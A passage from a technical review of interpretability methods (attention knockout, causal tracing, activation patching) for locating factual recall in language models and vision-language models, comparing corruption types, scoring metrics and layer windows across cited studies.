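Geva and colleagues kept only the examples that the model answered correctly, as later users of knockout generally do. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), which applies knockout to models that take audio, argues that the method's reliability depends on the model's accuracy on the test examples. This filter can still keep answers that the model got right without recalling them.

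Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the same 1,209 GPT-2 XL queries. They judged that the model could probably have answered 510 of them with a shortcut, such as inferring someone's nationality from their name. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact. They then built new sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL that separated these cases. To count as exact recall, for instance, an answer had to be correct and stable across at least five paraphrases, concern a well-known subject, and show no sign of a shortcut. They repeated the knockout experiment on each set:

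| Type of prediction | Fall when the last position can't read the subject | Fall when it can't read the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text, no fact involved | 7% | 50% |

Another set used invented subjects, so the model could rely only on shortcuts, and blocking the subject caused no drop.

These results strengthen Geva and colleagues' finding about the subject and weaken their finding about the other words. Reading the subject matters most when the model recalls a fact, as we would expect if recall works by reading the subject. Reading the other words matters at least as much when no fact is involved, so its effect can't be specific to recall. The original 60% is best understood as an average over recalled facts and guesses.

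### From two dips to an account of recall

Knockout shows that the last position depends on reading the subject in certain layers. It does not show what it reads there, or how that information came to be at the subject's position. Geva and colleagues used further tests to fill in these gaps and arrived at a three-step account:

1. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at its last token.
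2. The last position reads the relation from the other words.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's hidden state.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens to the subject's hidden state and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". They defined the attributes rate as the share of these 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. At the subject's last token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far higher than at other positions. The average of the subject's token embeddings gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so most of these associations must come from later processing.

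To find out which modules add them, Geva and colleagues used a test they call sublayer knockout, setting the outputs of either the MLPs or the attention modules to zero at that token, ten layers at a time. Zeroing early MLPs reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%. Choe and colleagues based their own zeroing experiment on this test but used a looser criterion for matching words. Both experiments measure the loss of words related to the subject rather than the loss of the right answer.

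To test the third step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention module's output at the last position and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the queries in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. For MLP outputs, the figures were 31.3% and 41%. When they blocked the last position from reading the subject, the rate for attention in GPT-2 XL fell to 30.2%. Blocking the other words reduced it to 31.5%, so extraction depends on both.

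The first step also seems necessary for the third. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's current hidden states with those from early layers as input to the attention modules, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. However, about three in ten GPT-2 XL predictions show no clear extraction by attention.

### Where information is and where it moves

According to Geva and colleagues, causal tracing tests where information is located, while their knockout method tests where it propagates. In GPT-2 XL, for example, restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token is most effective at layer 15, but the last position depends most on access to the subject in the middle and upper layers. These findings are compatible because the information can be present in the subject's column by layer 15 and reach the last position many layers later.

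Attention knockout also tests what is necessary for the intact model to produce the answer, not what is sufficient to restore it. Because it blocks only attention, it can't directly show what an MLP contributes, so Geva and colleagues also used sublayer knockout.

Geva and colleagues also differ from Meng and colleagues, who hypothesise that MLPs in the middle layers store the facts, by arguing that the lower MLPs store associations too. They looked at what individual MLPs add to the subject's hidden state and found words related to the subject from the earliest layers. For the rocket company United Launch Alliance, one of the main vectors that the MLP in layer 1 adds favours words such as "jet", "aircraft" and "rockets".

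The two studies measured different things, which explains part of the disagreement. Meng and colleagues tracked the probability of one answer, while the attributes rate counts any word related to the subject. An early MLP could add "aircraft" without adding the company's headquarters. Zeroing early MLPs also changes the input to every later layer, so the 88% fall doesn't prove that the early MLPs store the missing attributes. They might only process the name into a form that later MLPs use, which would fit Meng and colleagues' severing experiment.

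The other disagreement is about attention. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that attention copies what the MLPs have retrieved to the last position. Geva and colleagues found that, at the moment of extraction, the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th among about 50,000 tokens in the subject's hidden state, but first in the output of the attention module. Attention must therefore do more than pass on the subject's most prominent attribute.

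Geva and colleagues also found that some heads encode the association in their own weights. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps the token "iPod" to "Apple", among other words. They found a head with the relevant mapping for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. This is indirect evidence that MLPs are not the only place where the model stores facts. The analysis applied the heads' weights to single-token embeddings, whereas in a real run the heads receive hidden states that many layers have already changed.

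## How far do the results depend on the corruption, the score and the window?

Anyone repeating Meng and colleagues' experiment has to choose how to damage the subject, how to score the answer and how many layers to restore at once. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied all three, partly on the same model, GPT-2 XL. They found that each choice can change which parts of the model seem to matter.

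### Noise or a different subject

An experimenter can corrupt the prompt by replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum", instead of adding noise. The corrupted run then uses an ordinary prompt with a different right answer, and the two prompts form a counterfactual pair. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 such pairs from Meng and colleagues' data. Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football).

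They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, close to where Meng and colleagues had found it, but no peak stood out with a swapped subject. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped subject.

One possible reason is that swapping removes less information than noise does. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Both prompts are about a political leader and both answers are countries, so the comparison can't reveal components that deal with leaders or countries in general. Noise damages that shared information too. Swapping also adds information about the Colosseum, which favours "Rome" and remains in the states that the experimenter has not restored. If this explanation is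 right, the peak under noise is real, but part of it reflects processing that is the same for every landmark.

The other possibility is that noise disrupts the model's normal operation, since the model never encountered such embeddings in training. Zhang and Nanda found evidence for this in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should be completed with "Mary". Attention heads called Name Movers attend to a name from the last position and copy it. On intact sentences, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads behaved as usual with the two names exchanged. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads divided their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

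A second group of heads largely determines where the Name Movers attend. Restoring this group's clean outputs brought back all of the model's preference for "Mary" after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49), so the noise had damaged more than the information these heads carry.

Noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers produced a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did, and for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same result. Zhang and Nanda therefore don't conclude that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated.

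The results also depend on the amount of noise. Meng and colleagues used three standard deviations and found that one standard deviation made the total effect too small to study. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still complete the prompt correctly with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

The results also depend on which words the experimenter corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed most of the three main Name Movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three with most combinations of corruption method and score.

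### How unnatural are the resulting states?

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention, including patching, often push hidden states away from those the model produces on ordinary inputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), however, reports that in Gemma 3, hidden states kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals after steering, patching or noising, and their lengths stayed within the natural range.

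However, a state close to the natural ones can still produce the right answer in an unnatural way. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them and so produce the expected answer. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying interventions that had succeeded through a hidden pathway.

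Liu and Chen then looked for the same problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one type of intervention on subject-verb agreement. But that type uses training to search for a change that flips the answer, so it is more likely than copying a state to find an unnatural route. They didn't test noise added to embeddings, so the low figures for GPT-2 don't show that Meng and colleagues' method avoids the problem.

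In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose a third way to remove the subject. They distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm, by deleting information or by inserting misleading information that makes the model treat the input as a different one. To limit the second, they replace the subject's embeddings with a constant vector, learned so that the model performs as well as possible without knowing the subject.

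They compared the constant with noise on GPT-2 XL. The right answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored attention outputs at the last position, five layers at a time. The best window with the constant, layers 30 to 34, recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred around layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

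The higher peak comes partly from the method, because Li and Janson fitted the constant to make the restored run as close as possible to the clean one. They did the same for layers 15 to 23, so the fitting can't explain the low recovery there. Their results support Meng and colleagues' late site, where attention in the upper layers brings information to the last position, and suggest that noise had made this site less distinct.

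The evidence for the early site is less secure. Geva and colleagues also found, without corrupting the input, that the last subject token matters, which independently supports the site's token position. But the concentration of MLP effects around layer 16 depends heavily on noise. Researchers still use noise. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) uses Meng and colleagues' noise level of three standard deviations, and Park and Jo applied the usual noise to diffusion models in 2026.

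### Six scores for one result

An experimenter can score the same result in several ways. In the appendix of Meng and colleagues' paper, the right answer has an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run, 8.47% in the corrupted run and 15.0% when the experimenter restores the hidden state at the last subject token around layer 15.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 15.0 − 8.47 | 6.5 points |
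| Recovery rate | (15.0 − 8.47) / (27.0 − 8.47) | 35% |
| Relative change from the corrupted run | 100 × (15.0 − 8.47) / 8.47 | +77% |
| Recovery of log probability | ln(15.0 / 8.47) / ln(27.0 / 8.47) | 49% |

Restoring the state recovers about a third of the lost probability but half of the lost log probability. The figures differ because the steps from 8.47% to 15.0% and from 15.0% to 27.0% each multiply the probability by roughly 1.8, which makes them about equal on a logarithmic scale.

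The logit difference also requires a wrong answer, because it is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. This equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Zhang and Nanda use the answer to the swapped prompt as the wrong answer, such as "Rome" when the right answer is "Paris". They scale the difference so that it is 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run.

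Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 3% in the clean run and 10% in the corrupted run. If its probability stays at 10% in the restored run, the logit difference recovers by 24%. If the wrong answer's probability falls to 5% instead, the logit difference recovers by 54%, although the right answer has a probability of 15.0% in both restored runs.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary with those in the clean run:

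KL divergence = sum over all words of P(clean) × ln(P(clean) / P(other run))

The divergence is zero when the two runs give identical probabilities. The effect of restoring a state is how much it reduces the divergence. Meng and colleagues' three averages aren't enough to calculate this effect, because it depends on the probability of every word. If we treat all the wrong answers as a single word, the divergence falls from 0.148 to 0.048, a recovery of 68%.

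### Where percentages become unstable

Two knockouts can produce the same relative change in prediction probability even when one acts about twice as strongly on the answer. Drops from 0.80 to 0.32 and from 0.10 to 0.04 both score −60%, but if only the right answer's logit changes, the first requires lowering it by 2.1 and the second by 1.0.

The score also has a lower limit of −100% but no fixed upper limit. Large falls are therefore hard to tell apart. A fall of 5 in the natural logarithm of the probability gives −99.3%, and a fall of 10 gives −99.995%. The largest possible rise depends on the starting probability. An answer that starts at 0.80 can rise by at most 25%, while one that starts at 0.10 can rise by up to 900%. In an average over ten prompts, one rise of 900% would cancel nine falls of 100%.

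Relative change is most misleading when the denominator is small. In attention knockout, the denominator is the answer's probability in the intact run, which is rarely tiny because researchers usually keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. In causal tracing, dividing by the corrupted probability is riskier because more effective corruption makes the denominator smaller. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 is one percentage point but a relative change of +1,000%.

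Zhang and Nanda found this problem when they applied a score from earlier work to arithmetic in GPT-J. Half of the score was the change in the right answer's probability from the corrupted run, divided by its probability in that run. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping numbers, the score had an extremely pronounced peak in the MLPs. They traced the peak to the denominator, since the right answer usually had a tiny probability after the swap. When they used noise instead, that probability was usually larger and the peak was much less exaggerated.

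Recovery rates are unstable when the corruption barely changes the answer's probability. Suppose the clean, corrupted and restored probabilities are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.50 for one fact and 0.05, 0.04 and 0.06 for another. The recovery rates are 50% and 200%, with a mean of 125%. If we average the probabilities before computing the rate, we get 52%. The table above also uses probabilities averaged for each run, so its percentages may differ from the average percentage per prompt.

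The order of averaging and dividing has affected published results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studied a group of heads that earlier work had identified in GPT-2 small for the task with John and Mary. The original researchers had disabled everything outside this group and, by averaging before dividing, found that 87% of the logit difference remained. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the result was substantially higher, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

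*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) excludes prompt pairs with small denominators before computing recovery, which reduced one set from 256 pairs to 229. This makes the average more stable but limits it to prompts on which the corruption has a clear effect.

### How the score changes the location

The choice of score would matter less if it only stretched or compressed the numbers. But it can also change which positions seem important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position in GPT-2 XL, in windows of five layers, and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

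| Corruption | Ratio, using probability | Ratio, using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token seems over four times as important as the middle tokens when the corruption swaps the subject and the score is probability, but less important than them when the corruption adds noise and the score is the logit difference.

Probability gives more weight to the last token because it depends nonlinearly on the logits. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit raises a probability of 0.2% to 1.5%, but a probability of 20% to 65%. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the more natural unit, since each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the logits are nearly a linear function of that total. Probability exaggerates effects near the threshold where an answer becomes likely and compresses them elsewhere,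 and they warn that the resulting maps are too sharp.

Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the correct name, so restoring one of them should make that name less likely. But after a swap, the correct name has an average probability of only 0.03, so no restoration can lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower. One of these heads, in layer 11, had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability but detected it when they used the logit difference.

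When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005. They could then find neither of the two known heads of this kind by measuring probability, but they could still find them by measuring the logit difference.

### One layer or several

Restoring a window of layers together can have a larger effect than restoring its layers separately, as Guo and colleagues found in LLaDA. Zhang and Nanda measured the difference in GPT-2 XL, using noise as the corruption and probability as the score, as Meng and colleagues had. They restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token one layer at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Then they restored the same number of layers together. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers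 produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

They suggest two reasons. If only the MLP output in layer 15 is clean, the MLPs in layers 16 and 17 still process partly corrupted states and add corrupted outputs. Restoring all three outputs prevents this. Several layers may also together perform a computation that none of them can do alone.

The choice of score could also explain part of the gap. Suppose restoring each of two layers adds 1 to the right answer's logit, whatever the other does. If the answer's probability starts at 8.47%, restoring either layer alone raises it to 20.1%, a gain of 11.6 points. Restoring both raises it to 40.6%, a gain of 32.1 points, which is 1.38 times the sum of the separate gains even though the layers don't interact. The score can't explain the whole gap, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% across different scores, including the logit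 difference.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general formula for this gap. For two layers it is:

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B

With more layers, every pair, trio and larger group has its own interaction term, so a window of five layers has 26 such terms and a window of ten has 1,013. The formula was derived for putting corrupted values into a clean run, but the same arithmetic applies to restoration. Interactions can also be negative. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads reduced the logit difference by less than replacing only those of the 26 heads known to matter for the task.

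The choice of corruption also affects how much a single component interacts with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this interaction tends to be smaller when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads twice, once by restoring clean values in the corrupted run and once by putting corrupted values into the clean run. The rankings depend less on the direction of the test when the two prompts are close. Their correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only exchanged the two names, and 0.51 when it used entirely new names.

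*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers what single-component tests can miss. Suppose replacing one head's output changes the logit difference by 0.5. Tests that change one head at a time can't show whether it would still do so after another head had changed, because that requires changing both.

They ran this test on one connection in GPT-2 small's circuit for the task with John and Mary. They changed the head that directs a Name Mover and measured how much the Name Mover's own effect changed. The median change was only 2.6% of the effect's typical size. So interactions can be small enough to ignore, but only a joint test can show whether they are.

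Whether a window is needed can depend on the corruption. Meng and colleagues used windows because single MLP and attention outputs had negligible effects under noise. When Li and Janson replaced the subject with their learned constant, single attention layers had clear effects at the last position. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% of the lost probability, far more than other layers. A window centred on layer 32 would have combined these three with the less important layers 31 and 33.

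### What to report

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping the subject when a suitable pair exists, and using noise only when none does. They prefer the logit difference to probability. They also advise testing single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. Any result from a window should count as a joint effect of all its layers.

Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but they advise calculating several scores, because each has different weaknesses and calculating them takes little compute compared with running the model. The logit difference can rise because an intervention damages the model in general. In the corrupted run, the wrong answer often has a high probability, and damage that makes the model less certain of everything will lower that probability. The log probability of the right answer helps to detect this, but once that answer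 is the model's top choice, its log probability can hardly rise further, even if the model becomes much more confident.

Some recent studies follow this advice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports both the logit difference and the log probabilities of the two answers, for 160 prompt pairs on Qwen3-4B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses a logit-based score for patching, because its normalised values are more stable, and a probability-based score for the model's output layer.

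Reporting several scores need not require new experiments. If a knockout study publishes p₁ and p₂ for every prompt along with the relative change, readers can calculate the difference in probability and the change in log probability. They can also calculate the logit difference if the study includes the probabilities of one wrong answer.

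## What has to change when part of the input is an image?

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", an experimenter can corrupt the subject by adding noise to three tokens. When the input is a photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?", no short span of text names the subject. The words "this building" refer to the picture, which another network encodes as hundreds of vectors for the language model. Researchers who adapted causal tracing to vision-language models therefore had to decide again what to corrupt and what to restore. Their choices differ so much that a peak in the early layers can mean different things in different studies.

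### Hundreds of tokens instead of three

LLaVA-1.5 turns the photograph into 576 visual tokens. The seven models traced in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) use between 70 and 576 per image. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so with a ten-token question it has 586 × 32 = 18,752 hidden states, compared with 288 for the Space Needle prompt in GPT-2 XL. Restoring them one at a time is slow, and a single visual token may have little effect on its own, so researchers often restore groups of positions.

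Information about the building can spread to other patches inside the vision encoder, so the patches that show the building may not hold all of it. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this goes. The researchers made pairs of pictures that are identical except in one small region, where, for example, a traffic light turns red. The model had to judge whether a request was safe given the picture. They ran it on the unsafe picture and copied in hidden states from the safe one. The table gives the recovery rate averaged over the layers before the last position carries the answer.

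| Visual tokens copied | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Only the edited region | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| All except the edited region | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| As many random tokens outside the region | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The edited region contains only about 4–6% of the visual tokens, so each of its tokens matters far more than a token elsewhere. But the other tokens together restore about a third of the answer, and in InternVL3 they restore more than the region does. Corrupting only the patches that show the object would therefore leave part of the information intact.

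Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, added noise to an image, restored single states inside CLIP's vision encoder, and measured how far the image's similarity to a description such as "the lady with the blue shirt" recovered. The recovery barely correlated (0.062) with how much the restored patch overlapped a box around the described object.

Their measure of overlap makes this result hard to interpret. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One token they present as a mismatch has a recovery of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, but it could lie entirely inside the object's box. Other influential tokens had no overlap, so some of the effect comes from outside the box.

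Bhutani and colleagues didn't decide in advance where the important tokens would be. They blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded photographs until the model answered wrongly, and then ranked the visual tokens by an estimate of how much restoring each would help:

score of token i = (clean state − degraded state) · gradient of the log probability of the clean answer

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the state would most raise that probability, and the dot product measures how far restoration would move the state in that direction. In four models with a vision encoder, restoring the 12 to 23 highest-ranked tokens brought back half as many answers as restoring all the tokens. Restoring tokens in random order took four to fifteen times as many to reach the same level. A few tokens can therefore be enough to bring back that share of the answers, although the ranking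 is designed to select tokens that favour the right answer.

### Answers that don't need the picture

If a model can guess the answer from the question alone, damaging the image barely changes its prediction, so there is nothing to restore. In another part of their study, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of requests about a shared picture, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at the edge of a cliff. Qwen2.5-VL judged 43 pairs correctly with the picture and 23 without it.

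Bhutani and colleagues correct for such answers in a test where they replace the visual tokens' states at some layer with states from a plain grey image. They record the share of right answers that survive at that layer, ρ(l), and the share that survives when the replacement happens at layer 0, ρ(0). They then calculate:

share of image-dependent answers kept = (ρ(l) − ρ(0)) / (1 − ρ(0))

Suppose 40% of the answers survive at layer 0 and 70% at layer 10. The uncorrected 70% suggests that the model has already extracted most of the information it uses from the visual tokens by layer 10. The corrected figure is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 50%.

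### Several networks, and runs that have to line up

GPT-2 XL's hidden states all belong to one network, while a model like LLaVA has states in the vision encoder, the connector (the trained module that produces the visual tokens) and the language model. Restoring a patch inside the encoder differs from restoring the matching visual token later, because the encoder's remaining layers spread the restored information to other patches. Some connectors also merge neighbouring patches, so there is no longer one token per patch. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder and sends 280 image tokens directly into the language model. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a separate patching adapter for each of four model families, because images enter them in different ways.

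The clean and corrupted runs must also have the same number of tokens, or a saved state may have no matching position in the other run. Adding noise never changes the number of tokens, but replacing an image can, because some models, such as Qwen2-VL, produce more visual tokens for a larger image. Bhutani and colleagues gave both versions of each photograph the same pixel budget. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used image pairs of equal size. For another dataset, whose paired images differ in size, they aligned the runs from the end and copied only the states of the text after the image.

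When the image comes before the question and the model uses a causal mask, the visual tokens can't attend to the question, so changing a word in the question doesn't change their states. Restoring those states then has no effect, even if the model relies heavily on the image. Changing the image can alter the states of both the visual tokens and the text tokens that follow.

### Noise on the image

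*Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) proposed corrupting the image and restoring hidden states from the clean run. Palit, Pandey and colleagues then built a causal tracing tool for BLIP in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The version of BLIP that answers questions has three parts. An image encoder turns the image into 577 vectors, a question encoder processes the question while cross-attending to these vectors, and an answer decoder generates the answer from the question encoder's output.

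Palit and colleagues left the question unchanged and corrupted all 577 image vectors, multiplying them by a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and an adjustable standard deviation, ν. Meng and colleagues had instead added noise to embeddings. Palit and colleagues then restored one hidden state at a time, first in the question encoder and then in the answer decoder. Their score, Γ, is the recovery rate of the correct answer's probability.

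They needed questions that BLIP answers well, so they chose questions about colour from the COCO-QA dataset, such as "What is the color of the animal?" BLIP got 80% of these right, compared with 26% of the questions about location and 3% of those about counting. The counting score was low largely because BLIP tended to write digits where the dataset's answers were words.

To choose the noise level, they tried values of ν from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs each. Average recovery fell unsteadily as the noise grew and was negative at a few levels. They chose ν = 5 because less noise made restoration trivial and much more noise made it impossible.

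Almost all the recovery came from the last layers of each network. In the question encoder, which has layers 0 to 11, only states in layer 11 had a large effect, and they did so for every token of the question. In the answer decoder, the effect was concentrated in layers 9 to 11. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP might process the image and the question independently until the last layers, or that the last layers might override earlier ones that also matter.

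BLIP's design supports the second explanation. In GPT-2 XL, noise enters once, at the bottom of the grid, whereas every layer of BLIP's question encoder reads the image vectors again through cross-attention. If the experimenter restores a state after layer 5, layers 6 to 11 still add information from the corrupted image to it. A state restored after layer 11, the encoder's last layer, reaches the answer decoder without this further corruption. Late layers could therefore show the largest effects on the map even if the model had combined the image with the question much earlier.

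The noise is also unusual. Palit and colleagues write that they sample a single instance of noise for each image and multiply every patch embedding by it. If that instance is one number, it scales all 577 vectors by the same factor, and reverses their direction if it is negative, but the differences between patches keep their pattern. With ν = 5, about 8% of draws would fall between 0.5 and 1.5 and do little damage. Recovery rates are unstable when the damage is so slight, which might be one reason recovery doesn't fall steadily with more noise.

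### Why noise failed in LLaVA

Basu and colleagues first tried the standard method on LLaVA and on a multimodal version of the language model Phi-2. They added noise to all the visual tokens (576 in LLaVA and 729 in Phi-2) and to the words that refer to the image. Restoring MLP or attention outputs then produced no useful recovery, even when they restored windows of ten layers. They concluded that so much noise makes it difficult to return the model to its clean state.

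Tracing can still work when noise is added to hundreds of tokens. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* adds noise of three standard deviations to all visual tokens, which reduces accuracy to chance, and still measures the effects of single components. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the input image and sorts the positions into seven groups before restoring them.

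Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their noise often had too little effect. When they added noise of three standard deviations to all the visual tokens of the unsafe picture, the model's judgement changed for only 28 of 66 pairs. The median change in the logit difference was between 2.7 and 5.6, depending on the model, compared with 7.1 to 17.4 when they used the safe picture instead. But in the runs where noise did change the judgement, restoring the last position became effective within two layers of where it had with the image pairs.

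A likelier explanation for the failure in LLaVA is that Basu and colleagues restored too little at once, because they restored the outputs at only one position at a time. If that position is "building", the later layers still read from 576 damaged visual tokens, and if it is a visual token, 575 others remain damaged. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues restored either whole groups of visual tokens or the complete hidden state at the last position, which already contains what the model has gathered from the image. The damage is always reversible, since restoring all the visual tokens and the damaged words at the input would bring back the clean answer by definition.

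### Changing the words instead of the image

Basu and colleagues chose to leave the image intact and change the words that refer to it. For the photograph of the Space Needle, their procedure is as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the photograph and the question "Which city is this building located in?" The experimenter records the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the same photograph, but "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building". The question no longer requires the image, and the probability of "Seattle" should be low.
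3. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the changed question, copies in the clean MLP or attention outputs at one position, for one layer or a window of layers, and calculates the indirect effect.

The researchers applied this to VQA-Constraints, a set of 9,700 questions about images that they assembled from three sources: a general-knowledge test, questions about film directors, and the facts that Meng and colleagues used. For the last two, they searched the web for matching pictures. They labelled the phrase that refers to the image by hand in 100 examples from each source. GPT-4 then marked the phrase in most of the questions, and the researchers checked its work.

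In LLaVA-7B, the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects. When the researchers traced the text-only language model on which LLaVA is built, using written versions of the same facts, the important MLPs were in layers 4 to 7. Restoring a single layer was enough to produce a visible effect in LLaVA, while the text-only model needed a window of five layers. Windows of three layers gave the most consistent results in LLaVA, and the early attention modules also had an effect at that size. The early layers stood out in multimodal Phi-2 as well.

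Some questions contain a second condition in words, such as "in 2006" in "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006". For the words of that condition, Basu and colleagues found effects only with windows of at least six layers, and these covered both early and middle layers. They conclude that such questions draw on more of the model's stored knowledge than questions with a single condition, but the need for a wider window could equally mean that several layers each contribute a little.

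To find out how image information reaches the early MLPs, the researchers switched from intervening to measuring each visual token's attention contribution, which is the vector that attention adds from that token to another position. This measure takes into account the length of the vector as well as the attention weight. The contributions to the last word of "this building" were largest in the first attention layer and came mostly from visual tokens 540 to 576.

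With 24 tokens in each row, these 36 or so tokens are the patches along the bottom edge of the picture, an unlikely place to find a building. Basu and colleagues suggest that they summarise the image information relevant to the question. They could hold a summary of the picture, since the encoder's patches attend to one another, but the causal mask prevents them from adapting it to a question that comes later. They are also the visual tokens closest to the question, so the pattern might partly reflect a bias toward nearby positions. A large contribution alone does not show that the model needs these tokens, but blocking or replacing them would show whether it does.

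The same measurement shows a later transfer of information from "this building" to the last position, mainly through attention in layers 16 and 17. The contributions from attention were larger when LLaVA answered correctly. They predicted whether an answer was right with a score of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's own confidence scored 0.76.

### Does the early peak come from the image?

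The model receives the same photograph in the clean and corrupted runs of this experiment, so restoring the visual tokens' states could not change the answer. The runs first differ at the words "this building", so that is the earliest position where restoring a state can have an effect.

An effect in the lowest layers there is also expected. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied the hidden state of a changed word in the first layers, where that word is the only difference between the inputs. The average recovery peaked between 0.99 and 1.02, which shows only that undoing the change undoes its effect. When they changed the picture instead of a word, the early effect moved to the visual tokens. The last position began to carry the answer at the same layer in both cases, give or take one. So only the early effect's location depends on what the experimenter changed.

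Basu and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs, not complete hidden states, so their early peak isn't guaranteed in the same way. It shows that the early MLPs at "this building" contribute something that later layers use. But that contribution could simply be the meaning of the phrase, which leads the later layers to take the answer from the photograph and not from stored information about the Taj Mahal. "Seattle" has to come from the photograph, because nothing in the text names the Space Needle. The experiment can't show where the model recognises the building or where it retrieves the city, because the photograph is never damaged.

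This interpretation would also explain the difference between layers 1–4 and layers 4–7. "This building" is an ordinary phrase that needs little processing, whereas a text-only model has to combine the words in the name "Space Needle" before it can retrieve anything about the tower. The peak for the name could therefore come later even if both models stored the fact in the same place.

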